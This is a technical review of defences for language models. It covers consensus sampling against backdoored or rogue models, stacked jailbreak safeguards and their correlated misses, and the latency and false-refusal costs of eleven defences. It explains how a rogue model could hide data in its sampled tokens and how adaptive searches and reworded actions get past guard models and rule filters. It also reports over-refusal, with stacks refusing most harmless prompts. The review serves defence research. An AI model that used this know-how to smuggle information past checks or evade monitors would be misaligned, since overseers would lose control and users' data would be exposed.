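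The table compares consensus sampling with a plain mixture, which picks a source at random and always releases its image. Figures are percentages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | No image released | Image with a hidden number released |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0 (0–12) | 33 (17–53) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37 (20–56) | 0 (0–12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23 (10–42) | 0 (0–12) |
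| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10 (2–27) | 0 (0–12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0 (0–12) | 0 (0–12) |

The experiment used only 30 prompts, so it can't by itself rule out a failure rate as high as 12 percent. The mixture's 33 percent follows from the experiment's design, since one source in three was unsafe.

The test was also easy. For each prompt, the unsafe source assigned probability 1 to its own image and 0 to every other, which made the source stand out as clearly as possible. Kalai and colleagues chose this setup deliberately and describe the experiment as a sanity check. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was 1, which two separately trained models would never reach.

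In this set-up, each attempt should release an image half the time, because an ordinary source produces the draft two times out of three and the algorithm then releases it with probability 0.75. The expected abstention rates for R = 1 to 4 are therefore 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.3 percent, all within the measured intervals. The zero at R = 4 was probably luck, and in a longer test the system would probably abstain on about one prompt in 16.

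### The copyright method it extends

Consensus sampling grew out of a way to stop models from reproducing copyrighted work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a separate model on each. If q₁ and q₂ are the two models' probabilities for an answer y, the combined model uses:

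p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z

Z is the overlap between the two models, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any protected work, one of the models has never had access to it and could reproduce it only by coincidence. The combined model is at most 1/Z times as likely as that model to reproduce the work.

For example, suppose two models each recite a different memorised poem half the time and otherwise behave identically. Each poem has a probability of 0.5 under one model and essentially 0 under the other. Taking the minimum of the two probabilities therefore leaves the combined model with essentially no chance of reciting either poem.

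Vyas and colleagues tested a related filter on small images. They added copies of two pictures to the training data until the copies made up about 2 percent of it. The filter rejected 3.5 percent of the model's images, and none of 2,000 images that passed was a copy of either picture.

The copyright method closely resembles consensus sampling with s = 1. The main difference is that Vyas and colleagues train both models themselves and have no reason to expect sabotage, while Kalai and colleagues allow the unsafe models to behave in any way.

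### Long answers and missing probabilities

The greatest practical obstacle is that separately trained models may overlap very little on long answers. Vyas and colleagues measured how much two small language models disagreed about the next token. The disagreement, calculated as −log₂ of the overlap, averaged 0.228 bits, equivalent to an overlap of about 85 percent for one token. If disagreement accumulated at that rate, the overlap on a 100-token answer would be about one in seven million, and the system would abstain almost every time.

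This estimate is pessimistic, because one choice often determines later ones. For example, Kalai and colleagues note that two models may prefer different punctuation conventions, but each will probably continue with whichever one the answer has already used. The models in the test were also tiny by current standards, and overlap was better for the larger of the two sizes. Even so, Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a central limitation of their method.

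The algorithm also needs the probability that each model assigns to every token in the answer. Companies that rent out models often provide probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or for none. A developer who runs open models can get the full probabilities.

Those probabilities must also match how the model actually chooses its words. If a rogue model did its own sampling, it could report normal-looking probabilities while choosing words that encode a message. Kalai and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis but note that software can check that next-token probabilities add up to 1 and sample the tokens from them. The developer should therefore sample the tokens itself instead of accepting finished text from a supplier.

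The guarantees apply to one prompt at a time, so the risk accumulates over repeated requests. At R = 4, the limit of 2.3 bits per response means that a rogue model would need at least 29 responses to leak a 67-bit card number. That is much better than leaking it in one response, but an office assistant might send 29 messages in a single morning.

### Better suited to backdoors than to jailbreaks

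Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to be more useful against planted backdoors than against jailbreaks that work on many models. Suppose one supplier has trained a model to insert a security flaw into code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Models from other suppliers wouldn't react to the phrase, so they would give the flawed code a low probability and the algorithm would rarely release it.

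A widely effective jailbreak makes the same unsafe answer likely under every model. If three models would each write the school play with the solution in it, their agreement would make the algorithm more likely to release it. Shared mistakes weaken panels of judges in a similar way. Consensus sampling also would not prevent harms that depend on a pattern across many answers, such as giving worse advice to one group of people than to another.

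### Proposals for increasing overlap

Short answers with a fixed form are the easiest case. For example, two models that agree on a yes-or-no question automatically overlap. Kalai and colleagues also suggest chemical formulas and factual identifications. An agent's tool calls might also be suitable, since "send the summary to Maya" leaves little room for variation in style, but the paper leaves agents to future work.

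For longer answers, they propose steering all the models towards one standard way of writing. In one version, several large models each supply a short hint, and a small model that is unlikely to hide messages writes the answer from that hint. The large models could also check the finished answer. Alternatively, developers could train large models to keep their writing close to the small model's, or give one model several system prompts. The last option would increase overlap, but a backdoor in the model's weights could then affect every copy.

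Another proposal is to multiply the chance of release by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. With L = 3, the first answer in the three-model example would always be released once drafted, and the chance for the second would rise from 0.005 to 0.04. The system would abstain much less often, but the limit on risk would be eight times higher and a response could leak up to three more bits. Kalai and colleagues argue that real attackers may fall well short of the worst case, since they usually don't know the other models' probabilities. This is plausible, but part of the case for safety would then rest on an unproven assumption about the attacker.

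### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. If all R attempts fail, it shortlists the rejected drafts that came closest to acceptance and releases the one with the most support from the models that rated it highest.

The paper compares the two methods in simulations where fewer than half of the models are unsafe. The "safe rate" is the share of requests answered by a safe model, so an abstention lowers the safe rate of consensus sampling as much as an unsafe answer does. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

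| Method | Answered by a safe model | Abstained | Answered by an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |

The new method answers far more requests, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But users also receive more than twice as many answers from unsafe models. Neither figure measures harm directly, because consensus sampling is meant to release an unsafe model's answer when the safe models could easily have written it too.

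The new method's proof includes a term for requests on which every attempt fails, and assumes this term is negligible because R can be large. In the simulations, however, consensus sampling abstained on 72 percent of requests. In those cases the new method falls back on rejected drafts, and the proof gives no useful protection. When nobody can detect a harm, giving no answer is usually better than giving one that has already failed the only available check.

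### Agreement one token at a time

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) apply consensus sampling to each token instead of the whole answer. They wanted to keep useful behaviour that several training datasets teach and remove unwanted behaviour that only one teaches. In a controlled test, they trained two models to end every answer with a joke, but also trained one to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:".

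Ordinary consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, even with up to 64 attempts at each. Almost every answer started with a label that the other model would hardly ever write, so the overlap was close to zero. The token-by-token method takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each possible next token, rescales the results to add up to 1 and draws the next token from them. None of its 320 answers began with either label, and 305 ended with a joke.

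Narang and colleagues then trained a new model on such answers. It kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers and also produced no labels. Only this model runs in service, so users avoid the delay of consulting several.

This flexibility weakens the guarantee because the rescaling adds a little risk at every token. At the 0.228 bits per token that Vyas and colleagues measured, the limit on hidden information in a 400-token answer would be about 91 bits, enough for the whole card number. A real attacker might hide much less, but the proof would no longer rule out a leak of the full number.

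Two of the extensions by Narang and colleagues relax the demand for agreement. One lets similar phrases count as support for each other. When one model introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", this raised the number of answers that kept a joke from 5 to 111 out of 128. The other extension requires support from only a set number of models, called a quorum. With four models and a quorum of three, the system gave bad medical advice in 1 of 80 answers when one model had learned to give it, 13 when two had, and 36 when three had, which was enough to meet the quorum without the fourth.

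The researchers also tried the token method on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Kimi K2.6 through their companies' interfaces, which return only the most likely next tokens. Taking the minimum often led to abstention because the two lists had no token in common. A variant that uses the original model's probabilities when the others disagree worked much better. On GPT-3.5, it reduced an unwanted preference for particular animals from 64–75 percent of answers to 2.3 percent, measured as the excess over the original model. This fallback is only as safe as the original model, so it would not help a developer who suspects that the original contains a backdoor.

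## Seven safeguards stacked and attacked together

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and then together to test whether stacked defences make up for one another's misses. The separate measurements generally overestimated how safe a stack was and greatly underestimated how often it would refuse harmless requests.

### When two layers miss the same attack

Suppose an attack succeeds only if it gets past two layers, which miss p₁ and p₂ of all attacks. The share that gets past both is:

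joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. The table shows the result when each layer misses 20 percent.

| Correlation ρ | Calculation | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 | 13.6% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 | 20% |

If the two layers miss attacks independently, the second stops four-fifths of those that get past the first. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, it stops only about a third, and at a correlation of 1 it stops none.

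The formula applies only if both layers receive the same input, which isn't always true of a real stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore asked three separate questions:

- When someone attacks each safeguard separately, do the same harmful requests succeed?
- When every safeguard receives exactly the same prompts, do they miss the same ones?
- When someone attacks the assembled stack, how often does the attack succeed?

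### The safeguards and the test

The stack applied its safeguards in a fixed order, with the cheap text filters first.

| Order | Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing text that a language model finds very improbable |
| 2 | Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual surface statistics |
| 3–4 | Two probes | Read the main model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer, and block prompts that look harmful |
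| 5 | Guard model | Checks the prompt, and later the answer |
| 6 | Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a fixed system prompt meant to make refusals more likely |
| 7 | Perturbation vote | Takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt, as SmoothLLM does |

Any one safeguard could stop a request, so an attack had to get past all of them. The last two do so only indirectly, by changing what the main model receives, which may lead it to refuse.

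The researchers used 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and two open models from 2023. Vicuna-7B, the main target, has weak safety training, while Llama 2 7B refuses much more readily. They chose the weaker model because they could study shared failures only if the defences sometimes failed. The attacks were adaptive searches, and the researchers ran each one three times from different random starting points, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard.

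An automated grader judged each distinct response five times, and the majority verdict was used. The grader refused to judge 240 of the 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the main attack had succeeded. A second grader found 167 of those 240 harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, mainly difficult ones, and found more of them harmful than the automated graders had. Using the human labels did not change the main conclusions about correlation.

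### A strong guard model, until the attack changed

The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna under two different adaptive searches.

| Safeguard | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation vote | 65% | 19% |
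| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the first search. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. Each search against a defended model continued from the results of the search against the undefended model and so received more effort, which is why the two rates of 75 percent don't mean that those safeguards helped the attacker.

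The second search tried a median of 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the first. It was usually much less successful, but it got past the guard model about six times as often. The guard model classified the first search's prompts as jailbreak attempts but many of the second's as harmless.

Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard still held in 81 percent of attempts by the second search, but 78 percent of attempts failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard helped less than that figure suggests. The refusal-priming prompt, which had done nothing against the first search, gave the best protection against the second. A developer who tested with only one of these searches might have kept the wrong safeguard.

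The likelihood filter's success depended even more on the attack. It blocked every prompt from an older fixed attack that adds improbable text, but none of the 100 prompts it faced from the first search.

### The correlation with no safeguards at all

For the question about behaviours, the researchers recorded which of the 100 harmful requests succeeded against each safeguard, then compared the records. Correlations for the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

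However, the researchers also compared repeated runs of the first search against Vicuna with no safeguard. The correlation between two such runs averaged 0.620, even though there was no safeguard whose weakness could explain it. The highest correlation between two safeguards was only 0.026 above this baseline. The three comparisons behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094, so an excess of 0.026 is too small to show that the safeguards share a weakness.

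Most of the correlation comes from the requests themselves, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguard is in place. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the bare model reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171.

The safeguards are therefore not independent, so multiplying their failure rates would overstate the protection. But the study doesn't show that any two share a special weakness, because the attack and the choice of requests produce just as much correlation without the safeguards. A second set of runs with the other search led to the same conclusion, with a baseline of 0.296.

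The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were much lower, between 0.014 and 0.110. Two safeguards with very different failure rates can't have a correlation close to 1, so these low figures don't show that the guard fails on different requests. If the guard fails on 3 percent of requests and the likelihood filter on 72 percent, their correlation is only 0.11 even when the filter fails every time the guard does. The researchers measured about the same correlation for that pair.

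### Safeguards that did nothing

To answer the question about inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from the searches against Vicuna and tested every safeguard on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, the token-anomaly filter blocked 7, and the middle-layer probe blocked 30.

On these prompts, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because both passed every prompt to Vicuna and returned its answer. A correlation that high would normally suggest a completely shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the undefended model in such comparisons, so that researchers can recognise safeguards that are doing nothing.

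This also limits what we can learn from the 15 correlations in the behaviour test. Fourteen of those pairs include at least one of the four nearly idle safeguards. The remaining pair, the refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation vote, had a correlation of 0.530, below the baseline. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how two effective safeguards fail together, which a developer choosing between them would want to know.

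A safeguard can also block many prompts without adding protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so its results were almost identical to those of the undefended model (correlation 0.965).

### Attacking the assembled stack

A developer who has tested safeguards separately can estimate how a stack of them will perform by counting the requests that succeeded against every safeguard in the stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of attacking the assembled stacks directly, using the first search on Vicuna. All figures are attack success rates.

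| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Measured by attacking the stack | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

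The full stack let through so few attacks that the comparison can't separate the combined effect of its members from the effect of the guard model alone. In the other five stacks, more attacks succeeded than expected from the separate tests. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack improved on its best member by about 7 percentage points, but the expected improvement was about 17.

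Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to safeguards interacting once they are assembled. For the pairs, chance in the searches may explain most of the gap. An adaptive search doesn't succeed on the same requests every time. Suppose someone runs it twice against bare Vicuna, with a success rate of 74 percent and the baseline correlation of 0.62. The formula gives the share of requests that succeed both times:

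0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667

The estimate would thus show two non-existent safeguards reducing attack success from 74 to 67 percent. This is the same figure as the estimate for the two probes, which did almost nothing against this search. An attacker needs only one successful prompt, so a request that fails by chance in one of several tests shouldn't count as protected.

The results on Llama 2 were similar where attacks succeeded often enough to compare. Without safeguards, 15 percent of attacks succeeded. With the six-member stack, 6.3 percent succeeded, compared with an estimate of 1.3 percent. The refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3 percent, so the other five members added no measurable protection. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, though a search with a larger budget might have found an attack that worked.

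In an earlier version of the study, the separate tests gave an estimated attack success rate of 19 percent against six safeguards without the guard, but the search against the assembled six found no working prompt. The current version uses three runs instead of one and sets the blocking thresholds on a separate collection of prompts. Its estimate is too low rather than too high. Because the error reversed after these changes, the result is a weak basis for predicting exactly how any other stack would perform.

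Other research has also defeated whole pipelines of safeguards, so a developer can't treat the number of layers as a measure of security.

### Refusals that no single safeguard caused

The drawback for harmless users was clearer. The main test used JailbreakBench's 100 benign prompts, written as harmless counterparts to its harmful ones. The researchers also used 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

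| System | JailbreakBench benign prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 8% | 16% |
| With the guard model | 26% | 35% |
| With the refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, estimated from separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, measured together | 83% | 99.5% |

The estimate counts a prompt as refused if at least one safeguard led to a refusal when tested alone. On the JailbreakBench set, the stack refused all 60 of those prompts and another 23 for which no safeguard alone had led to a refusal.

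Compared with the guard model alone, the full stack reduced the first search's success rate from 3 to 2 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It also raised false refusals from 26 to 83 percent, a very poor trade for a general assistant. But both sets contain unusually borderline questions, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

The thresholds were also stricter than intended. The researchers had set the filters and probes to block 1 percent of 805 general instructions, but at the same threshold the middle-layer probe blocked 26 percent of the JailbreakBench benign prompts. A developer therefore needs to test thresholds on the kinds of questions users will ask.

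### How order changes what a later layer receives

If several filters read the same original prompt and any one can block it, their order does not affect which prompts get through. It affects only the compute used, because a lightweight filter placed first can block some prompts before a guard model has to run. Order affects the answer when one layer changes the input to a later one.

The refusal-priming prompt changes the system instructions, and the perturbation vote changes the spelling of the user's request. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. For example, Vicuna might answer a question about how to shoot a portrait in poor light, even with the refusal-priming prompt. But if the perturbation vote also scrambles some letters, the primed model may react to "shoot" and fail to register "portrait". If it refuses most of the altered copies,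 the user gets a refusal.

The study tested the seven safeguards in only one order, so it can't show which order is best. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same safeguards in another order as a different system that needs its own test.

The same problem would arise with response rewriting. A guard model that checks the draft before Aligner corrects it may reject an answer that Aligner could have repaired. Checking the corrected version instead makes the user more likely to get an answer and lets the guard catch harm that Aligner missed. D-Judge needs the opposite order, with the guard checking first, because it is designed to make harmless answers sound dangerous.

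If a rewriter runs after consensus sampling, the guarantee wouldn't cover anything harmful it adds, because the guarantee applies only to the text whose probabilities the models calculated. For tool calls, the permission check should come immediately before the tool runs. Otherwise another component could, for example, change the recipient of an email after the check had approved it.

### How far the results apply to newer models

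Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B are small and old, and the study covered only single-prompt jailbreaks. Its exact correlations shouldn't be applied to current models. The results differed even between these two models. Adjusting for the difficulty of the requests removed 71 percent of the average correlation on Vicuna but only 34 percent on Llama 2.

Stronger models make the measurement harder. Few attacks succeeded on Llama 2, and the correlation between undefended runs varied from 0.171 to 0.504. This baseline was too unstable for the researchers to tell whether the correlation between any pair of safeguards exceeded it. The problem would probably be worse with the newest models.

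Some evidence suggests that stacks of guard models still help on more recent systems. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations on two small, newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their largest recommended stack had two guards on the prompt, a step that modified the prompt, and three guards on the answer. It reduced attack success by 100 percent on the first model and 96.3 percent on the second. It also rejected about 8 percent of the harmless prompts from XSTest, which are designed to look dangerous. Without the stack, neither model rejected any of them.

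A stack with only two prompt guards reduced attack success by 90.4 and 84.8 percent and rejected 1.2 percent of the same harmless prompts. For many services, it would be a better choice than the larger stack.

These reductions may not hold against a determined attacker. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, which they acknowledge could miss attacks aimed at particular defences. They also avoided the strongest proprietary models, partly because attacks on them almost never succeeded in trial runs.

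Their tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 suggest that the guards' misses overlap moderately. When used to check the model's answers, Llama Guard alone reduced average attack success by 67 percent and WildGuard alone by 70.8 percent. Together they reduced it by 83.7 percent, whereas the reduction would have been about 90 percent if their misses had been independent. The 90 percent figure is approximate because it is calculated from averages over several attacks and two models, but adding the second guard clearly helped.

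### Stacks with rewriting or tool permissions

None of the seven safeguards rewrites an answer or restricts a tool, so the study doesn't show how rewriting or tool restrictions would combine with guard models. The closest evidence on rewriting comes from the test of D-Judge with Circuit Breaker, which together left attack success at 3.0 percent. Multiplying their separate reductions predicts about 4.0 percent, so there was no sign of harmful overlap. But the attacks depended on a judge that D-Judge could mislead, which favoured the combination.

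For tools, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which should have been blocked. A set of 174 rules searched the text of each action for dangerous patterns, and four language models acted as separate judges.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. Used together, they still missed 5.2 percent, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their misses were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent. Combined with one of these judges, they missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if the misses were independent.

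Yang expresses such results as an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint failure) / ln(√(p₁p₂))

Two independent layers would give n = 2. For the two judges, n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge together, it is about 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. One pair, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, counted as only 1.26 layers when a request for human review didn't count as stopping an action.

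These results support putting ordinary software rules beside a model that judges actions, rather than adding a second similar model. They don't prove that rules and judges fail independently, because the data were too sparse to rule out a meaningful correlation. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who knows which patterns the rules search for can write an action that avoids them.

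The rules were much less useful on subjects they were not written to cover. On a separate set of actions, mostly involving cloud services and software infrastructure, they missed 52.9 percent of the dangerous ones. Adding a group of cloud rules reduced overall misses by the rules by 20 percent, but the new rules caught no dangerous action that any panel of three judges had missed. As with the middle-layer probe on Llama 2, improving one layer's score did not make the stack more protective.

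Progent's permission rules can limit who may receive email, and that limit holds however an attacker words the message. Because the rules don't depend on spotting dangerous patterns, there is stronger reason to expect them to protect the system when the judge fails. The judge would still have to detect harmful messages to permitted recipients.

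## Delay, false refusals and lost accuracy: eleven defences compared

The full stack tested by Alotaibi and Ahmed refused 83 percent of harmless prompts. Defences can also slow a system down and make its answers less accurate. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (July 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured all three side effects for eleven defences, each used alone. Their benchmark covers six open models with roughly 4 to 16 billion parameters.

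### What the benchmark measured

For the safety test, the researchers used the unsafe prompts from XSTest, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The prompts are plainly unsafe questions with no jailbreak, and nobody adapted them to the defences. The test therefore measures whether a defence makes a model better at refusing direct requests, so a defence against jailbreaks could be useful even if it made no difference here.

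The researchers measured false refusals with everyday requests from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations, and with XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. They measured accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems), IFEval and three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The published percentages fit 200 unsafe and 250 safe XSTest prompts, but the paper reports 250 unsafe and 200 safe. The percentages also fit about 250 Open Assistant requests, but the paper reports 1,000.

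The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. Refusals are full refusals, and response times are relative to the undefended model.

| Defence | What it does | Unsafe prompts accepted | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Open Assistant requests refused | Maths problems solved | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% | 1.0× |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks prompts containing improbable text | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% | 1.1× |
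| Llama Guard | Checks the answer with a guard model | 25.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 55% | 1.0× |
| Self-Exam | Has the model check its own answer | 25.6% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 55% | 1.1× |
| Self-Defend | Has the model check the request first | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% | 1.1× |
| Intention Analysis | Has the model work out the user's intention first | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1% | 0.8× |
| PriorityGoal | Tells the model to rank safety above helpfulness | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 48% | 0.8× |
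| In-Context Defense | Adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt | 35.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 54% | 0.7× |
| Self-Reminder | Reminds the model to answer responsibly | 27.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 54% | 0.8× |
| Self-Paraphrase | Has the model reword the request first | 31.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 32% | 1.5× |
| Retokenization | Splits words into unusual tokens | 25.5% | 12.9% | 29.0% | 32% | 0.7× |
| SmoothLLM | Takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt | 27.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 44% | 6.1× |

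Some defences sped Mistral up because they led it to write shorter answers.

Self-Defend gave by far the best protection, cutting acceptance of unsafe prompts from 28 to 1 percent, but in this form it refuses too many safe requests for use in a general assistant. It refused four-fifths of the safe XSTest prompts and two-thirds of the everyday requests. With Self-Defend, Mistral solved only 1 percent of the maths problems, presumably because it refused most of those too.

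Self-Defend worked much better on Llama 3.1 8B, where it reduced unsafe acceptance from 7.5 to 1.5 percent, refused 4.4 percent of everyday requests and left maths accuracy unchanged. The method relies on the main model to judge requests, and Llama seems to be a better judge than Mistral. PriorityGoal's results varied just as widely between models. It cut unsafe acceptance on DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 18.1 to 7.5 percent but raised it on Llama from 7.5 to 25.6 percent, while Llama's maths accuracy fell from 81 to 8 percent. A developer therefore can't rely on a defence's results from another model.

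### Paraphrasing the prompt

Self-Paraphrase has the model reword the user's request and then answer the new version. The rewording is meant to destroy a carefully built attack. On plain unsafe prompts, the defence made five of the six models less safe. The largest change was on Llama, where acceptance of these prompts rose from 7.5 to 31.5 percent.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase often preserves the harmful intent. That would explain why paraphrasing didn't help, but not why it made things worse. A likely reason is that the model replaces blunt wording, which would have triggered a refusal, with something milder.

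Rewording can also change a harmless question. One XSTest prompt asks, "Why should black beans never be president?" With Llama Guard in place, the model replied that beans don't meet the legal requirements for public office. With Self-Paraphrase, it discussed the Fifteenth Amendment and the right to vote regardless of race, probably because the paraphrase no longer mentioned beans.

Paraphrasing did the most harm to instructions about format. Llama's score on IFEval fell from 75 to 18 percent, a larger loss than Aligner caused by rewriting GPT-4's answers. If the paraphrase drops "in exactly three lines", the model cannot recover the limit.

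### A recommended filter that refuses ordinary requests

Zhang and colleagues say that simple rule-based defences, such as a perplexity filter, are often the safest default for general assistants. A perplexity filter needs little computation and is the same kind of check as the likelihood filter in the seven-layer stack.

The recommendation is based on accuracy. With the filter, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores were unchanged to three decimal places on all three models for which the paper reports them. But the filter fully refused 42.9 to 44.9 percent of Open Assistant requests, depending on the model. Elsewhere, the paper describes rule-based checks as the most prone to false refusals.

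These results are compatible because exam questions are tidy prose. The filter probably let them all through, so the accuracy tests couldn't detect its main fault. Real users make typing errors, write fragments and paste in code, all of which can look improbable. The refusal rate was nearly the same on all six models because the filter checks only the prompt and would block the same requests whichever model it was used with.

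The exact refusal rate is less certain because it doesn't fit the measured answer lengths. With the filter on, the average Open Assistant answer was 8 to 10 percent longer, but replacing thousands of words of normal answers with short stock refusals should have made it much shorter. The length figures may leave out blocked requests, or the two tests may have used different settings.

The filter also did little for safety. It reduced acceptance of unsafe prompts by at most 3.5 percentage points, and by half a point or less on four of the models. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a perplexity filter against jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B. The filter reduced the success rate of GCG, which uses improbable strings, from 42 to 33 percent. The success rate of PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, stayed at 70 percent. A looser threshold would refuse fewer ordinary requests but block even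 fewer attacks. On this evidence, a perplexity filter is a poor default for a general assistant.

For consumer products with moderate risk, Zhang and colleagues recommend checking answers with a guard model such as Llama Guard. Its false refusals were close to those of the undefended models, but it reduced unsafe acceptance on only four of the six models, by at most four points. On the Llama model, accuracy also fell from 31 to 9 percent on law questions and from 53 to 15 percent on health questions, but hardly changed on maths. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 9 percent is about what guessing would achieve. A drop this large suggests that the system blocked the answers or returned them in a form the grader couldn't read. A company building a legal or medical assistant would want to find out which before using this defence.

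### How the delays add up

SmoothLLM was by far the slowest defence. Zhang and colleagues report that it increased delay and energy use on Llama by more than 400 percent, and their detailed figures show that both rose by about 500 percent, to roughly six times the original. The number of output tokens also rose about sixfold on every model, which suggests that SmoothLLM generated six answers for each one the user received.

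Reading extra text takes a model much less time than writing it. Llama Guard raised the average input on Llama from 67 to 789 tokens, but the measured response time didn't increase.

The delay also depends on how the checks are arranged. Suppose a model takes 2 seconds to write an answer, and the system runs three checks of 0.5 seconds each.

| Arrangement | Calculation | User waits | Total checking time |
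|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 2 | 2.0 s | 0 s |
| Three checks on the answer, one after another | 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 3.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Three checks on the answer, all at once | 2 + 0.5 | 2.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Three checks on the prompt, while the model writes | the longer of 2 and 0.5 | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |

Checks run in sequence add their delays together, while checks run in parallel add only the delay of the slowest. If the slowest of the three took 1.2 seconds, the parallel arrangement would take 3.2 seconds in total. The developer pays for every check either way. Running SmoothLLM's copies in parallel would likewise remove most of the extra wait but none of the extra energy use.

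Microsoft's *Performance and latency* distinguishes the response time of one call from throughput, the number of tokens a whole deployment can process per minute. Running checks in parallel shortens response time but uses as much capacity as running them one after another. On a busy service, requests may have to queue for a free processor, which brings back some of the delay.

Parallel checks also make slow responses more common than you would expect from the average response time. If each of the three checks independently stalls in 1 of every 100 requests, at least one will stall in about 3 of every 100, and the user has to wait for it.

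Repeating the three checks before each of an agent's seven tool calls would add 10.5 seconds in total if the checks run in sequence, or 3.5 seconds if they run in parallel.

### Streaming and checks that time out

Defences that check the complete answer, such as D-Judge, prevent streaming because the user might read something the check would have blocked. In the example above, an undefended assistant might show its first words after a fraction of a second, while the parallel version shows nothing for 2.5 seconds.

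A system can compromise by checking the answer in pieces. Microsoft's Azure AI service runs a group of classifiers on both prompts and answers. According to documentation quoted in a developer forum thread, *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, the service by default collects streamed text in a buffer, checks it and then releases it, so the answer arrives in bursts. A developer in the thread switched to an asynchronous filter, which checks the text without holding it back, and reported a dramatic improvement in speed. But with this filter, a harmful passage may reach the user before the filter reacts.

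Developers also have to decide what happens when a check doesn't finish in time. A system that fails open releases the answer unchecked, while one that fails closed withholds it. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, one in 1,000 is an attack, and checks time out on 1 percent of requests at random. Each day, failing closed would withhold answers to about 999 harmless requests, while failing open would release about one unchecked reply to an attack.

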